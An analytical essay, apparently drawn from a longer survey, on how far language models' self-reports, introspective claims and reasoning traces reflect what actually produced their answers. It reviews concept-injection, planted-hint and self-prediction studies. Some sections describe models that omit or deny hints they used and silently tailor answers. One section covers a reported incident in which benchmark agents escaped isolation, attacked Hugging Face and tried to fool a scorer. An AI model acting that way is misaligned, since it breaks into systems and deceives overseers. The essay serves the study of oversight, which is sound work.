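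The tracing study didn't test whether even small models' reports depend on their internal states, so we can't use it to determine whether larger models' reports do. Its author adds that a failed test on a model with a billion parameters would be ambiguous, since the ability might appear only in larger models. Outsiders also can't repeat the word counts for leading commercial models without their training text. Anthropic does publish a constitution in which it asks Claude to express uncertainty about whether it is conscious. Claude's hedging may therefore be as much a product of training as OLMo 2's denials, but something inside the model could still affect that hedging.

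### Learned words can still depend on states

People also learn to describe themselves. Children learn from adults when to say "it hurts", and nobody concludes that their reports of pain are only evidence about their parents. Likewise, a thermometer's maker prints the scale before the thermometer has measured anything. Where the words came from explains a report's form, but not what causes the report on a given occasion.

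The tracing study accepts this comparison and argues that people's reports deserve trust because of other evidence, such as the regular way their reports change with the strength of a stimulus. Researchers have much less evidence of this kind for models, and the ratings in *Don't Ask* show how a report can respond to internal states without tracking the right one.

The fact that a report came from training therefore weakens one argument for believing it, but is no reason to think it false. We can no longer argue that Haiku probably wouldn't have mentioned carrying unless it had carried.

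The effect of wording may depend on the subject. The tracing study was mostly about consciousness and feelings, and wording made the least difference when the question was whether the model is made of parameters. Explanations of reasoning could be less sensitive to wording than claims about experience, though they may still come straight from the training text.

A report has no *demonstrated* weight if nobody has shown that it would have been different had the state it describes been different. A reader then has no grounds for assigning it a likelihood ratio above 1. OLMo 2's statements about consciousness fit this description. The case for giving the questionnaire answers no weight is stronger, because Contreras compared them with behavior and found almost no relation for four of the five traits.

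The claim that no such report *could* have weight is much stronger, and it needs a reason why a model's internal states can't influence what it writes about them. Role play doesn't rule out that influence, since an actor who complains in character that the room is cold may be saying so because the theater is cold. Shanahan himself, writing with Comsa, has credited a model with a minimal form of introspection. The gaming problem affects only reports that the training text makes likely anyway. Even the tracing study's author says a machine's reports would count if it gave the same answer however the question was framed and changed that answer when researchers altered an independently identified state. The author regards concept injection as a first, though unreliable, example of such a change.

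## The case for weight that has to be earned

Researchers could supply the evidence that models' self-reports have so far lacked by checking the reports against what the model was really doing. On the view that weight has to be earned, a report deserves weight only to the extent that such checks have shown reports of that kind to be accurate. Some kinds may deserve a lot of weight and others none, and researchers have to repeat the checks for each newly trained model.

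Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, gave the first full plan for such checks. They wanted to know whether AI systems have experiences or desires that matter morally. They considered existing models' statements about this spurious, because the models were imitating people or giving answers that human raters had rewarded. But they thought the right training might make such statements informative.

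### Questions with known answers

The plan starts with questions whose answers researchers can check. They might ask a model how accurately it answers questions on some topic, or whether it looks for wheels when deciding if a picture shows a car. They train it to answer correctly, but hold back whole categories of questions for testing. If it does well on categories very unlike those in its training, it may have learned a general way of consulting its own states. It might then also answer truthfully about desire or pain, even though nobody can check those answers.

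Perez and Long aren't confident that this last step will work. Reports about reasoning depend on it less, because "Why did you answer the way you did?" is one of the questions they would train models to answer. They expected interpretability research to supply the correct answers eventually, and the work tracing how a model adds 36 + 59 is an early example.

A model could pass these tests without consulting its own states. It could learn about its abilities from its training text, or write many answers on a topic and judge its competence from those. Perez and Long suggest filtering the text and limiting how much the model can write before it answers. They also propose a control model, which gets similar questions that don't call for introspection, such as a question about the average accuracy on SAT math questions instead of its own accuracy. Researchers would then divide the first model's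 probability of giving a particular report, such as that it has a desire, by the control's. If those probabilities were 60 and 20 percent, for example, the ratio would be 3.

This is a precursor to the likelihood ratio, but it compares two models rather than one model with and without the state. A result of 3 would show that the extra training had changed the answer, but not that the model's states had.

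Perez and Long would also check whether reports stay the same when the question is reworded, whether slightly different versions of the model agree, and whether the model keeps its answer when given contrary evidence, as someone who has just stubbed a toe would when given an argument that people never feel pain. Failing these tests makes a report less credible, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the state in question, just as a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" may well feel pain.

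Passing consistency tests proves less than failing them. The models Contreras tested answered his questionnaire very consistently but still described their own habits inaccurately. Post-training could also make a model repeat a false denial as consistently as a true one.

The most useful check compares a model's reports with its internals. Perez and Long suggest that a report and an internal indicator can support each other even if both are doubtful. That is true only if the two could have disagreed. The "consciousness" direction doesn't meet this condition because researchers defined it by models' own claims.

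In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan object that the training might produce a "mysterious" ability to introspect, in which nobody can identify the causal link between a state and the report of it. Checking the model's internals would help, as far as the tools allow. But the objection also depends on what introspection requires, and researchers have set very different standards for it.

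### Four standards for introspection

Comsa and Shanahan propose a deliberately lightweight definition of introspection. They say a model's statement about itself counts if it correctly describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the statement.

Comsa and Shanahan's definition covers the temperature example. With its temperature set low, Google's Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, noted how plain the sentence was, and concluded that its temperature was low. The setting had influenced the sentence, which then influenced the conclusion. The definition excludes Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They think the model was almost certainly imitating human writers.

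Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person correctly reports having a fever. The fever caused the report, so the light definition counts this as introspection, even though anyone else could have read the thermometer.

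Song and colleagues require privileged access instead. They count a process as introspection if it gives information about an AI's internal states more reliably than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The third party must have no special knowledge of the situation. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger. You can tell you are hungry without observing your own behavior, but other people have to go by your expression or what you say.

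This criterion excludes the temperature example, because another system could judge the elephant sentence with just as little computation. It would include a model that read its temperature from internal settings, if an outsider could reach those settings only with a compute-heavy probe.

This standard allows for differences in computation, so a model's report could count as introspection even if it were less accurate than an attribution graph, which takes far more computation to produce. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 wouldn't count, though, because anyone who remembers school arithmetic could have suggested that it carried the 1.

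*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions. The first two are accuracy and grounding. The third, internality, requires the model's internal state to influence the report without passing through text the model has already written. This excludes the temperature example and the case of a model that infers from its own strange replies that someone has manipulated it.

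The fourth condition is a second-order representation, meaning that the model internally represents another of its own states. Suppose researchers stimulate the part of a network that makes it write "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer the question, and then write "love" only because of the stimulation. The sentence is accurate, but the model could have written it without first representing anything about its own state.

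The paper doesn't demonstrate second-order representations directly. In its main experiment, the model has to say whether it detects an injected thought, because a push toward "love" wouldn't by itself make it say "yes". A "yes" therefore suggests a further step in the model's processing.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the step has to be second-order. They set two conditions for introspection. First, the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone, which is their version of privileged access. Second, the states that produce the report must represent something about other states, for example that an answer was a guess. Merely using an internal state isn't enough, because a model does that when it classifies a review as angry, and nobody thinks that is introspection.

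They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could detect injections reliably without representing the model's states as states, so it fails their second condition. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, adopt the four conditions but are more generous about anomaly detection, which they count as introspective access if the report is grounded and internal, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer.

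The table applies each standard to three cases, including some that its supporters don't discuss.

| Case | Comsa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | *Emergent Introspective Awareness* | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model correctly infers its temperature from its own text | Admits | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes |
| Stimulation makes a model write "I am thinking about love" | Admits | Probably admits | Excludes | Excludes |
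| A rule reports altered activations when they exceed a certain size | Admits | Probably admits | Unclear | Excludes |

### Informative reports that aren't introspection

None of these standards measures how far a report should change a reader's mind. The person with the fever isn't introspecting, but someone who hasn't seen the thermometer should still take their report seriously. The message printed by the rule about the size of activations would be excellent evidence of an injection if it appeared after 90 percent of injections and 1 percent of the time otherwise.

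A report can also meet a standard for introspection and still deserve very little weight. A model's guess about its temperature meets the light definition whenever the guess is right and the temperature helped cause it. But in Song and colleagues' experiments, models guessed the temperature no better than chance.

Privileged access still matters because it affects whether a report adds to what the reader already knows. A nurse who has read the thermometer learns nothing new when the patient says "I have a fever." Similarly, a report that a reader could have predicted from the prompt and the answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that reader, although it might help someone who has seen neither.

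How widely we can trust a model's reports may depend on whether it has second-order representations. A model that used only the rule about size would miss any injection that left the size unchanged. A state that represented "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and Singh and colleagues list this breadth as one sign of real self-monitoring. Another sign is that the model uses the information, for instance to hedge its answers.

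Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, sets aside the question of what counts as introspection and measures only how much information a model's output carries about a controlled change to its computation. When asked whether anything had changed, none of eight open models answered better than chance. One of them gave the same answer every time, so its answers carried no information, but its stated confidence carried some that a researcher could use, whether or not it counts as introspection. Given one altered and one unaltered run, a reader who guessed that the less confident answer came from the altered run would be right about 65 percent of the time.

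### How much a "yes" is worth

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a report on a reader's confidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50 percent means odds of 1, and a probability of 1 percent means odds of 1 to 99. For a claim H and a report R, the rule is:

P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)]

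In words, the odds after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept in about 20 percent of trials, and it never claimed to detect one in 100 control trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. At a rate of 3 percent, 100 trials would pass without a false alarm about 5 percent of the time, since 0.97<sup>100</sup> is roughly 0.05. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3 percent, so the likelihood ratio of a "yes" is at least about 0.20 / 0.03, or 6.7.

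A reader who thought an injection was as likely as not would move from even odds to odds of 6.7 to 1, or 87 percent. A reader who gave it a 1 percent chance would move to odds of 6.7 to 99, or about 6 percent. In ordinary conversations, where almost nobody injects anything, most such claims would be false unless the actual false-alarm rate were far below 3 percent.

A "no" is much weaker evidence. The model fails to report the injection in about 80 percent of injection trials and reports none in nearly all control trials, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.8. A reader who initially thought an injection was 50 percent likely should lower that estimate only to about 45 percent.

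The figure of 6.7 is less certain than "at least" suggests. The 20 percent comes from tests with 50 concepts, at the layer and strength that worked best. If the true rate were 10 percent, the ratio could be as low as 3.3. The ratio could also be higher, because the 20 percent leaves out trials in which the model said "yes" but named the wrong concept. A false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent would raise the ratio to 40.

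Asking again doesn't justify multiplying by 6.7 a second time. The ratios multiply only if the reports are independent given whether there was an injection, and two answers from one model may come from the same quirk.

### Different rivals and different wording

The ratio of 6.7 compares an injected concept with no injection. In the same paper, Opus 4.1 also noticed 9 out of 100 random patterns injected at a much greater strength. If the alternative is a strong random pattern, a "yes" favors an injected concept by a ratio of only about 2.2.

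Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in none of the control trials, 10.9 percent of the injection trials and 48.5 percent of the trials with a manipulated prompt. Its "yes" is therefore strong evidence of an injection if the only alternative is that nothing happened. But a "yes" is only 0.22 times as likely after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, so it is evidence against an injection when those are the two possibilities. If they were equally likely beforehand, a "yes" lowers the probability of an injection from 50 to 18 percent.

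Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect only a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Gemma's results fit that conclusion well, but the results for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, are more mixed. One wording of the question let Llama choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no intervention. It chose "thought injection" in 40.2 percent of injection trials, 17.3 percent of manipulated-prompt trials and 11.7 percent of control trials.

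Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because the model mistook injections for manipulated prompts almost as often as it identified them. But the model was still about 2.3 times as likely to answer "thought injection" after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, and 3.4 times as likely as after no intervention. These figures somewhat overstate its ability, since Singh and colleagues chose the layer and strength at which it did best, and it was near chance with another wording. Even so, a model's answers can give a reader some information when it fails their test.

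To rule out other explanations for a model's reports, Ferrara compares altered runs with unaltered runs, with runs given random changes meant to be equally disruptive, and with guesses by a copy of the model that sees only the visible text. Ferrara attributes a report to the specific change only if it does better than all three comparisons. However, Ferrara properly matched the level of disruption for only one of the eight models.

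The wording of the question matters too. When the researchers asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it said yes 20 percent of the time with no injection and 42 percent of the time with one.

Zou and colleagues found an even larger effect of format. They altered one of ten positions in a text, or none, and asked models which one, if any, had changed. When they labeled the positions A to J in order, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly reported a change in 3 percent of unaltered trials. With the digits 0 to 9 in shuffled order, it did so in 87 percent. It found the right position in 46 percent of altered trials with the letters and 36 percent with the digits. The shuffled digits made its reports much weaker evidence, mainly by increasing false alarms.

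### Why "I carried the 1" can't borrow the ratio

We can't apply the ratio of 6.7 to Haiku's "carried the 1". That figure describes how Opus 4.1 reports a present state that an experimenter has just created. Haiku is a different model, and it was explaining a past step in its own arithmetic. To calculate a ratio for its report, we would need to know how often it reports carrying when it carries and how often it reports carrying when it doesn't. In the traced sum, it apparently reported carrying when it hadn't. One case can't establish a rate, but it gives no reason to assume that false alarms are rare.

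Collecting more explanations wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose Haiku reported a carry for 36 + 59 but not for 32 + 45. It could give both reports without describing how it actually added, because the digits alone show which sum needs a carry on paper. A better test would keep the sum the same and change how the model adds, perhaps by suppressing one of its internal paths. If the explanation stayed the same, it would be poor evidence of how the model adds.

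*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends checks that depend on the type of report. If a model reports that a particular feature produced its answer, researchers should remove the feature and see whether the model becomes less likely to give that answer. If it reports using a piece of information, they should see whether a probe can find that information in its activations. They should also reword the question, and test whether the model is more confident in its explanation when the explanation matches the mechanism.

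Researchers could trace how a model computes a sample of sums, compare the results with its explanations and, if the two match, rely on its explanations of other sums without tracing those too. People do the same when they test a thermometer a few times and then use it. This would be useful because tracing often gives no satisfying insight. But the computations that are easiest to trace may also be the ones that models describe best, so the sample could make the model's reports look more reliable than they are.

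## Do stated reasons match what produced the answer?

Tracing a model's computation takes skilled work and often fails, so researchers more often check its stated reasons with an easier test. They add something to the prompt that will push the model toward a particular answer, then see whether the model's explanation mentions the addition. Because they added this influence themselves, they know about it without looking inside the model.

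### Planted cues

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by a few worked examples. In one version, they arranged the options so that the correct answer to every example was A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when A was wrong. When cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy across 13 kinds of task fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

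Turpin and colleagues asked a model whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence. Without biased examples in the prompt, the model wrote that Rooney plays soccer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of the game, so the sentence is plausible. When the examples favored answer A, in this case "implausible", it wrote that the phrase isn't common in soccer, so the sentence is implausible. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. The shoppers who denied that position had affected their choice of stockings made a similar omission.

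Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to write long traces before they answer. It used six kinds of hint. The hint could be a professor's stated preference for one option, an earlier choice of that option that appeared to be the model's own, or a symbol marking the right options in the examples. It could also be an answer placed in the question's metadata, in the code that would grade the response, or in the prompt with a statement that someone had obtained it through unauthorized access.

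The researchers counted only cases where the model switched to the answer the hint suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. The reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

A model's disclosure rate also determines how much a reader can learn when the model doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a model reports relying on a hint 25 percent of the time when the hint changed its answer, and never when it didn't. The model is then 0.75 times as likely to leave the hint out if it changed the answer as if it didn't. A reader who started at a 50 percent probability that the hint changed the answer should lower it only to 43 percent when the model doesn't mention the hint. If the disclosure rate were 90 percent, the reader should lower it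 to 9 percent.

### Newer models

Some newer models have disclosure rates close to 90 percent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

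Models were least open about hints that appealed to their own earlier answer (35.5 percent) or to someone else's opinion (53.9 percent), though Young had expected them to be least open about hints in metadata and grading code. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. That seems too strong, because a keyword search can't distinguish admitting that a hint mattered from merely mentioning it, and a short answer leaves out most of what is in a trace. Still, a user who sees only the answer will learn about far fewer hints than one who also reads the trace.

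These rates also depend on who or what judges the traces. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The choice of method is too small an effect to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but it could account for small differences between models.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied a cue closer to those found in ordinary use. They asked 15 open models about matters of judgment, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included evidence of the user's leanings. Some prompts summarized those leanings, while in others the model had to infer them from raw material such as Slack messages or browsing history. The evidence appeared either in the user's message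 or in the output of a software tool. The researchers counted a trace as disclosing the influence only if it contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user. In earlier studies, any mention of the cue had generally been enough.

All 15 models disclosed less often when the evidence came from a tool than when the user supplied it, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap in disclosure between user and tool evidence ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 model. The largest model, the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed the same pattern. Each of the 11 models that Gema and colleagues checked could identify the preference from the raw material more than 80 percent of the time, and disclosure still differed by 13 or 14 points when the two forms of evidence were equally clear. Failure to understand the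 material therefore does not fully explain the difference.

A low disclosure rate matters less if the model rarely follows the cue anyway. Gema and colleagues therefore calculate how often a model tailors its answer silently:

silent tailoring = (share of answers that follow the cue) × (1 − disclosure rate)

If half of a model's answers followed the cue and it disclosed this in 40 percent of those cases, it would have silently tailored 30 percent of all its answers, meaning it followed the cue without saying so. The OLMo models seldom disclosed preferences they had read in a tool's output, but they also seldom followed them. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models often followed preferences without disclosing that they had. Every model silently tailored its answers more often with tools, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

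Asking for openness helped only some models. When Gema and colleagues told models to name the source of all relevant information and explain how it had shaped the answer, the gap between information from the user and information from a tool narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, it did so mainly because the model tailored more answers to preferences in the user's message without saying so.

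These results bear on semantic invariance, the requirement that a report stay the same when the wording or setting changes but the process it describes doesn't. The comparison between user and tool comes close to testing this, because the evidence had the same wording in both places. The test is imperfect because moving the text may change how a model uses it as well as how openly it reports that use. But the comparison includes only answers that followed the preference, so traces that often mention its influence in one setting and seldom in the other are at least an inconsistent guide to what influenced the answer.

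### What an omitted cue leaves open

A trace that omits a cue leaves out part of the cause, but the steps it describes may still have produced the answer. In the Rooney example, the bias toward A may have led the model to write that the phrase isn't common in soccer, and that claim may have led it to answer "implausible". The explanation would then be accurate but incomplete, because it omits why the model made a dubious claim. Alternatively, the model may have settled on A before it wrote anything, in which case the claim made no difference. The hint test gives the same result in both cases. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also doesn't test whether the trace produced the answer.

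The test also doesn't show why a model leaves out a cue. The cue may act through processing that the model can't access and so can't report. Or the model may be able to report the influence but have learned in training not to.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question and then used one. A denial like this is worse than an omission because it adds a false report to a trace that would otherwise only be incomplete.

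### Changing the trace

Researchers can test whether the written steps matter by changing them and seeing whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) did this with Claude models by cutting the steps short, adding mistakes and rewording them. Rewording made little difference, which suggests that the models weren't relying on the exact phrasing. Cutting the steps short or adding mistakes often changed the answer on some tasks but rarely did on others. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written steps.

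In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati's research group trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models learned from traces that recorded the steps of a standard search algorithm, while others learned from traces that belonged to unrelated mazes. The models trained on unrelated traces found paths about as well as the others, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Writing a trace can therefore help a model even if its content is irrelevant to the problem. However, relying on the content of irrelevant traces would not have helped these models during training, so the result doesn't show that large models ignore the content of traces written in English.

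A more recent paper, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), tested how models respond to a single mistake. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its solution (for example, by changing a 2 to a 7), deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue from there. The table shows how often Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google, then reached a wrong answer.

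| Problems | Correct answers without interference | Wrong answers after a planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| School math | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The planted mistakes were changed numbers or operations in school math and misleading statements in the other two sets, so Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations. Misleading statements in school math led to wrong answers 6.5 percent of the time, while changed numbers in difficult arithmetic from the hard reasoning set did so 64.5 percent of the time. Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation to difficulty.

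Judging by the paper's own figures, the kind of mistake also seems to matter. On the computational problems in the hard set, which include the same difficult arithmetic, misleading statements led to wrong answers only 19 to 24 percent of the time. A changed number in the middle of a long calculation is harder to ignore than a confident false remark about the calculation.

Recovering from mistakes in a trace doesn't show that the model had no use for the trace, though Jia and Mu call the traces on easy problems "decorative" because the model recovered from nearly every mistake. A person who sees a 7 in their working where the problem says 3 will use the 3, and may still need the rest of the working. One of the three models Jia and Mu tested had been trained specifically to reason, and it recovered from mistakes more often at every level of difficulty. A model that catches a mistake in its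 trace may be making more use of the trace than one that copies the mistake.

The experiment is more informative when a mistake does spread, because the model's answer then depends on the trace. Continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused more words from the planted mistake, which suggests that the mistake often caused the wrong answer, though some may be slips the model would have made anyway. The models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the percentages probably don't apply to current ones. The pattern may still hold, though which problems count as harder will depend on the model.

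### Problems that need written working

A model computes each token in a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down. A calculation that needs more steps has to continue through the text. This would explain why the model in *The Last Word Often Wins* did better as it wrote more of its trace.

A model can read that a professor favors answer B and choose B with almost no calculation and without writing anything down, so hint experiments test written reasoning where the model needs it least. A model that leaves out its use of hints 75 percent of the time may still write down most of the intermediate results in a long proof, because it couldn't finish the proof without them.

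Reading a model's reasoning traces may help detect complex plans, because the model may have to work them out in writing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used simple methods of reading traces to catalogue cheating by models in its own tests. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) concludes that the approach may be promising for detecting models that reason about complex harmful actions.

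Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that guarantees the written steps produce the answer. A model translates a question into a computer program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The method works only for questions that can be turned into code, and the program doesn't show why the model wrote it rather than a different one.

Similarly, the argument from necessity shows that the model needs to write something, but not that the words mean what they seem to. This is more of a worry when a trace states a motive than when it gives intermediate results in arithmetic, where changing a written number often changes the answer accordingly.

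### Reading motives from traces

In July 2026, investigators had to judge the motives of hundreds of AI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into this way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

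OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research study about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning traces. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, more than by stealing answers.

That conclusion rests partly on what the agents wrote. The investigators had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. Ninety-seven expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 percent, and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent.

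METR labels these counts "detected apparent reasoning" and warns that its researchers had no time to inspect the classifications closely. It adds that the two most common motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might seek other agents' transcripts to learn about the scorer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and often took on the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Other copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI had also withdrawn the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents, so the investigators couldn't question it. Readers can check little of this because OpenAI allowed only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning into the report and METR had to paraphrase the others.

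These caveats mostly concern whether the investigators understood the traces correctly. Even if they did, the reasons in the traces may not have influenced what the agents did. The agents' behavior is good evidence that some of those reasons did. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But after reading a paper about the benchmark, they believed the scorer would check *how* they had obtained it. They spent days trying to fool this check, and some risked failing their own tasks to find out more about it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Their behavior would make little sense if the belief stated in their traces had played no part. METR also searched for agents that were shaping their written reasoning to fool the scorer and found none.

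The traces may still have left out an important cause. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's instructions so readily. Such training could act like a planted cue that never appears in the trace. If it did, counting only the 21 agents that mentioned helping others would understate how much cooperation mattered. Investigating this was outside the scope OpenAI had agreed to.

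The obvious test would be to rerun the agents after telling them truthfully how the scorer works. If most of them no longer attacked Hugging Face, the motive in their traces would have been real. In a forum discussion of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter complained that the investigators apparently couldn't run such experiments.

### Separating the cue from the trace

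For ordinary questions, researchers can run a cleaner experiment that changes the cue and the trace separately. In the Rooney example, they would collect one trace that the model wrote with the bias toward A and one without it. They would cut both off just before the answer, since models tend to copy an answer that the trace states outright. Then they would pair each trace with each version of the prompt.

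If the answer depended only on the trace, the written steps produced it, and the bias worked by shaping them. If it depended only on the prompt, the steps had no effect on it. It seems more likely that the answer depended on both, and the mix would show roughly how much of the bias's effect passes through the steps.

The researchers would also have to check that the words in the trace affect the answer through their ordinary English meaning, since the maze experiments showed that text can help a model even when its content is irrelevant. They could edit the trace to read that the phrase *is* common in soccer and see whether the answer changes to "plausible". Editing an irrelevant sentence by a similar amount should not change the answer.

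The most informative version of this experiment would test current models on problems they can't solve without writing out their reasoning. If the answers followed the edited reasons, and the cue had no effect when the trace was held constant, readers could treat such traces as good evidence of how the models reached their answers, though not of why they wrote those steps. If the cue still had a large effect, the stated reasons would be missing part of the cause, even on the problems where there is most reason to trust them.

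## Do models know themselves better than an outsider could?

If a second system with the same information would have described a model the same way the model describes itself, the model's report may still be true, but it deserves only the weight of a good guess. People's self-reports can have the same limitation. In a study by Nisbett and Wilson, participants who read a job applicant's file and rated her intelligence explained their ratings no better than observers who had never seen the file.

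Some definitions of introspection require a model to know itself better than an outsider could. This comparison affects how much a model's reports are worth, whether or not we call the ability introspection.

### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Looking Inward* by asking models about their own hypothetical behavior. For example, they asked what the second letter of a model's answer would be if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". A model that would answer "Togo" should say "o". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then separately asked it to continue the list and checked its prediction against its answer.

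Models were bad at predicting their own behavior without training. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 32.6 percent of the time, about the same as if it had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a model, M1, on 30,000 examples of its own behavior. They trained a different model, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behavior, and tested both on sets of questions left out of the training. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted its own behavior and the other's.

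| Predictor | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so one model being a better predictor overall can't explain the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples, so giving the outsider more data didn't help much. But the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points for the weaker GPT-3.5.

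Binder and colleagues also checked whether M1 was only repeating what it had learned about itself in training. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behavior. This changed how it answered other questions too. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent, so they had partly kept up with the change. However, the researchers did not test an M2 that had seen the same 1,000 answers, and it might also have anticipated some of the change.

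The models failed on questions about long responses, such as what the main character would be called in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over outsiders in predicting whether they would drop an answer when the user asked "Are you sure?", a question of more practical interest. Llama predicted this correctly 74.5 percent of the time, and a GPT-4o trained on Llama's behavior did so 76.5 percent of the time. A stronger outsider can even do better than the model itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), researchers trained two models to predict whether an answer was correct, and Qwen2.5 72B judged Llama 3 70B's answers better than Llama did.

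Binder and colleagues suggest that M1 predicts itself by self-simulation. The model would work out its answer ("Togo") in its earlier layers and pick out the second letter in its later ones. This would explain the failures on long responses, since a model can't compute a whole story before it writes the first word. This remains a hypothesis, since they didn't look for the mechanism inside the models.

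### How similarity can pass for self-knowledge

A model may predict its own behavior better than another model can because it is more like itself than any other model is, even if it has no special access to its own reasoning. Similarly, someone who shares her twin's tastes can predict the twin's order in a restaurant better than a stranger could. She can do this by deciding what she would like herself, without any access to her twin's mind.

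Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that allows for this. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some near-twins that differed only in the random numbers their training had started from. They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

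ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, ΔMeta, they asked the model a question such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and recorded how strongly it favored each reply. They then calculated how well model A's ΔMeta correlated with model B's ΔDirect, for every pair of models and for each model paired with itself. If models have special access to their own probabilities, A's replies should match A's probabilities better than they match a very similar model's probabilities, by more than the similarity between the two models would predict.

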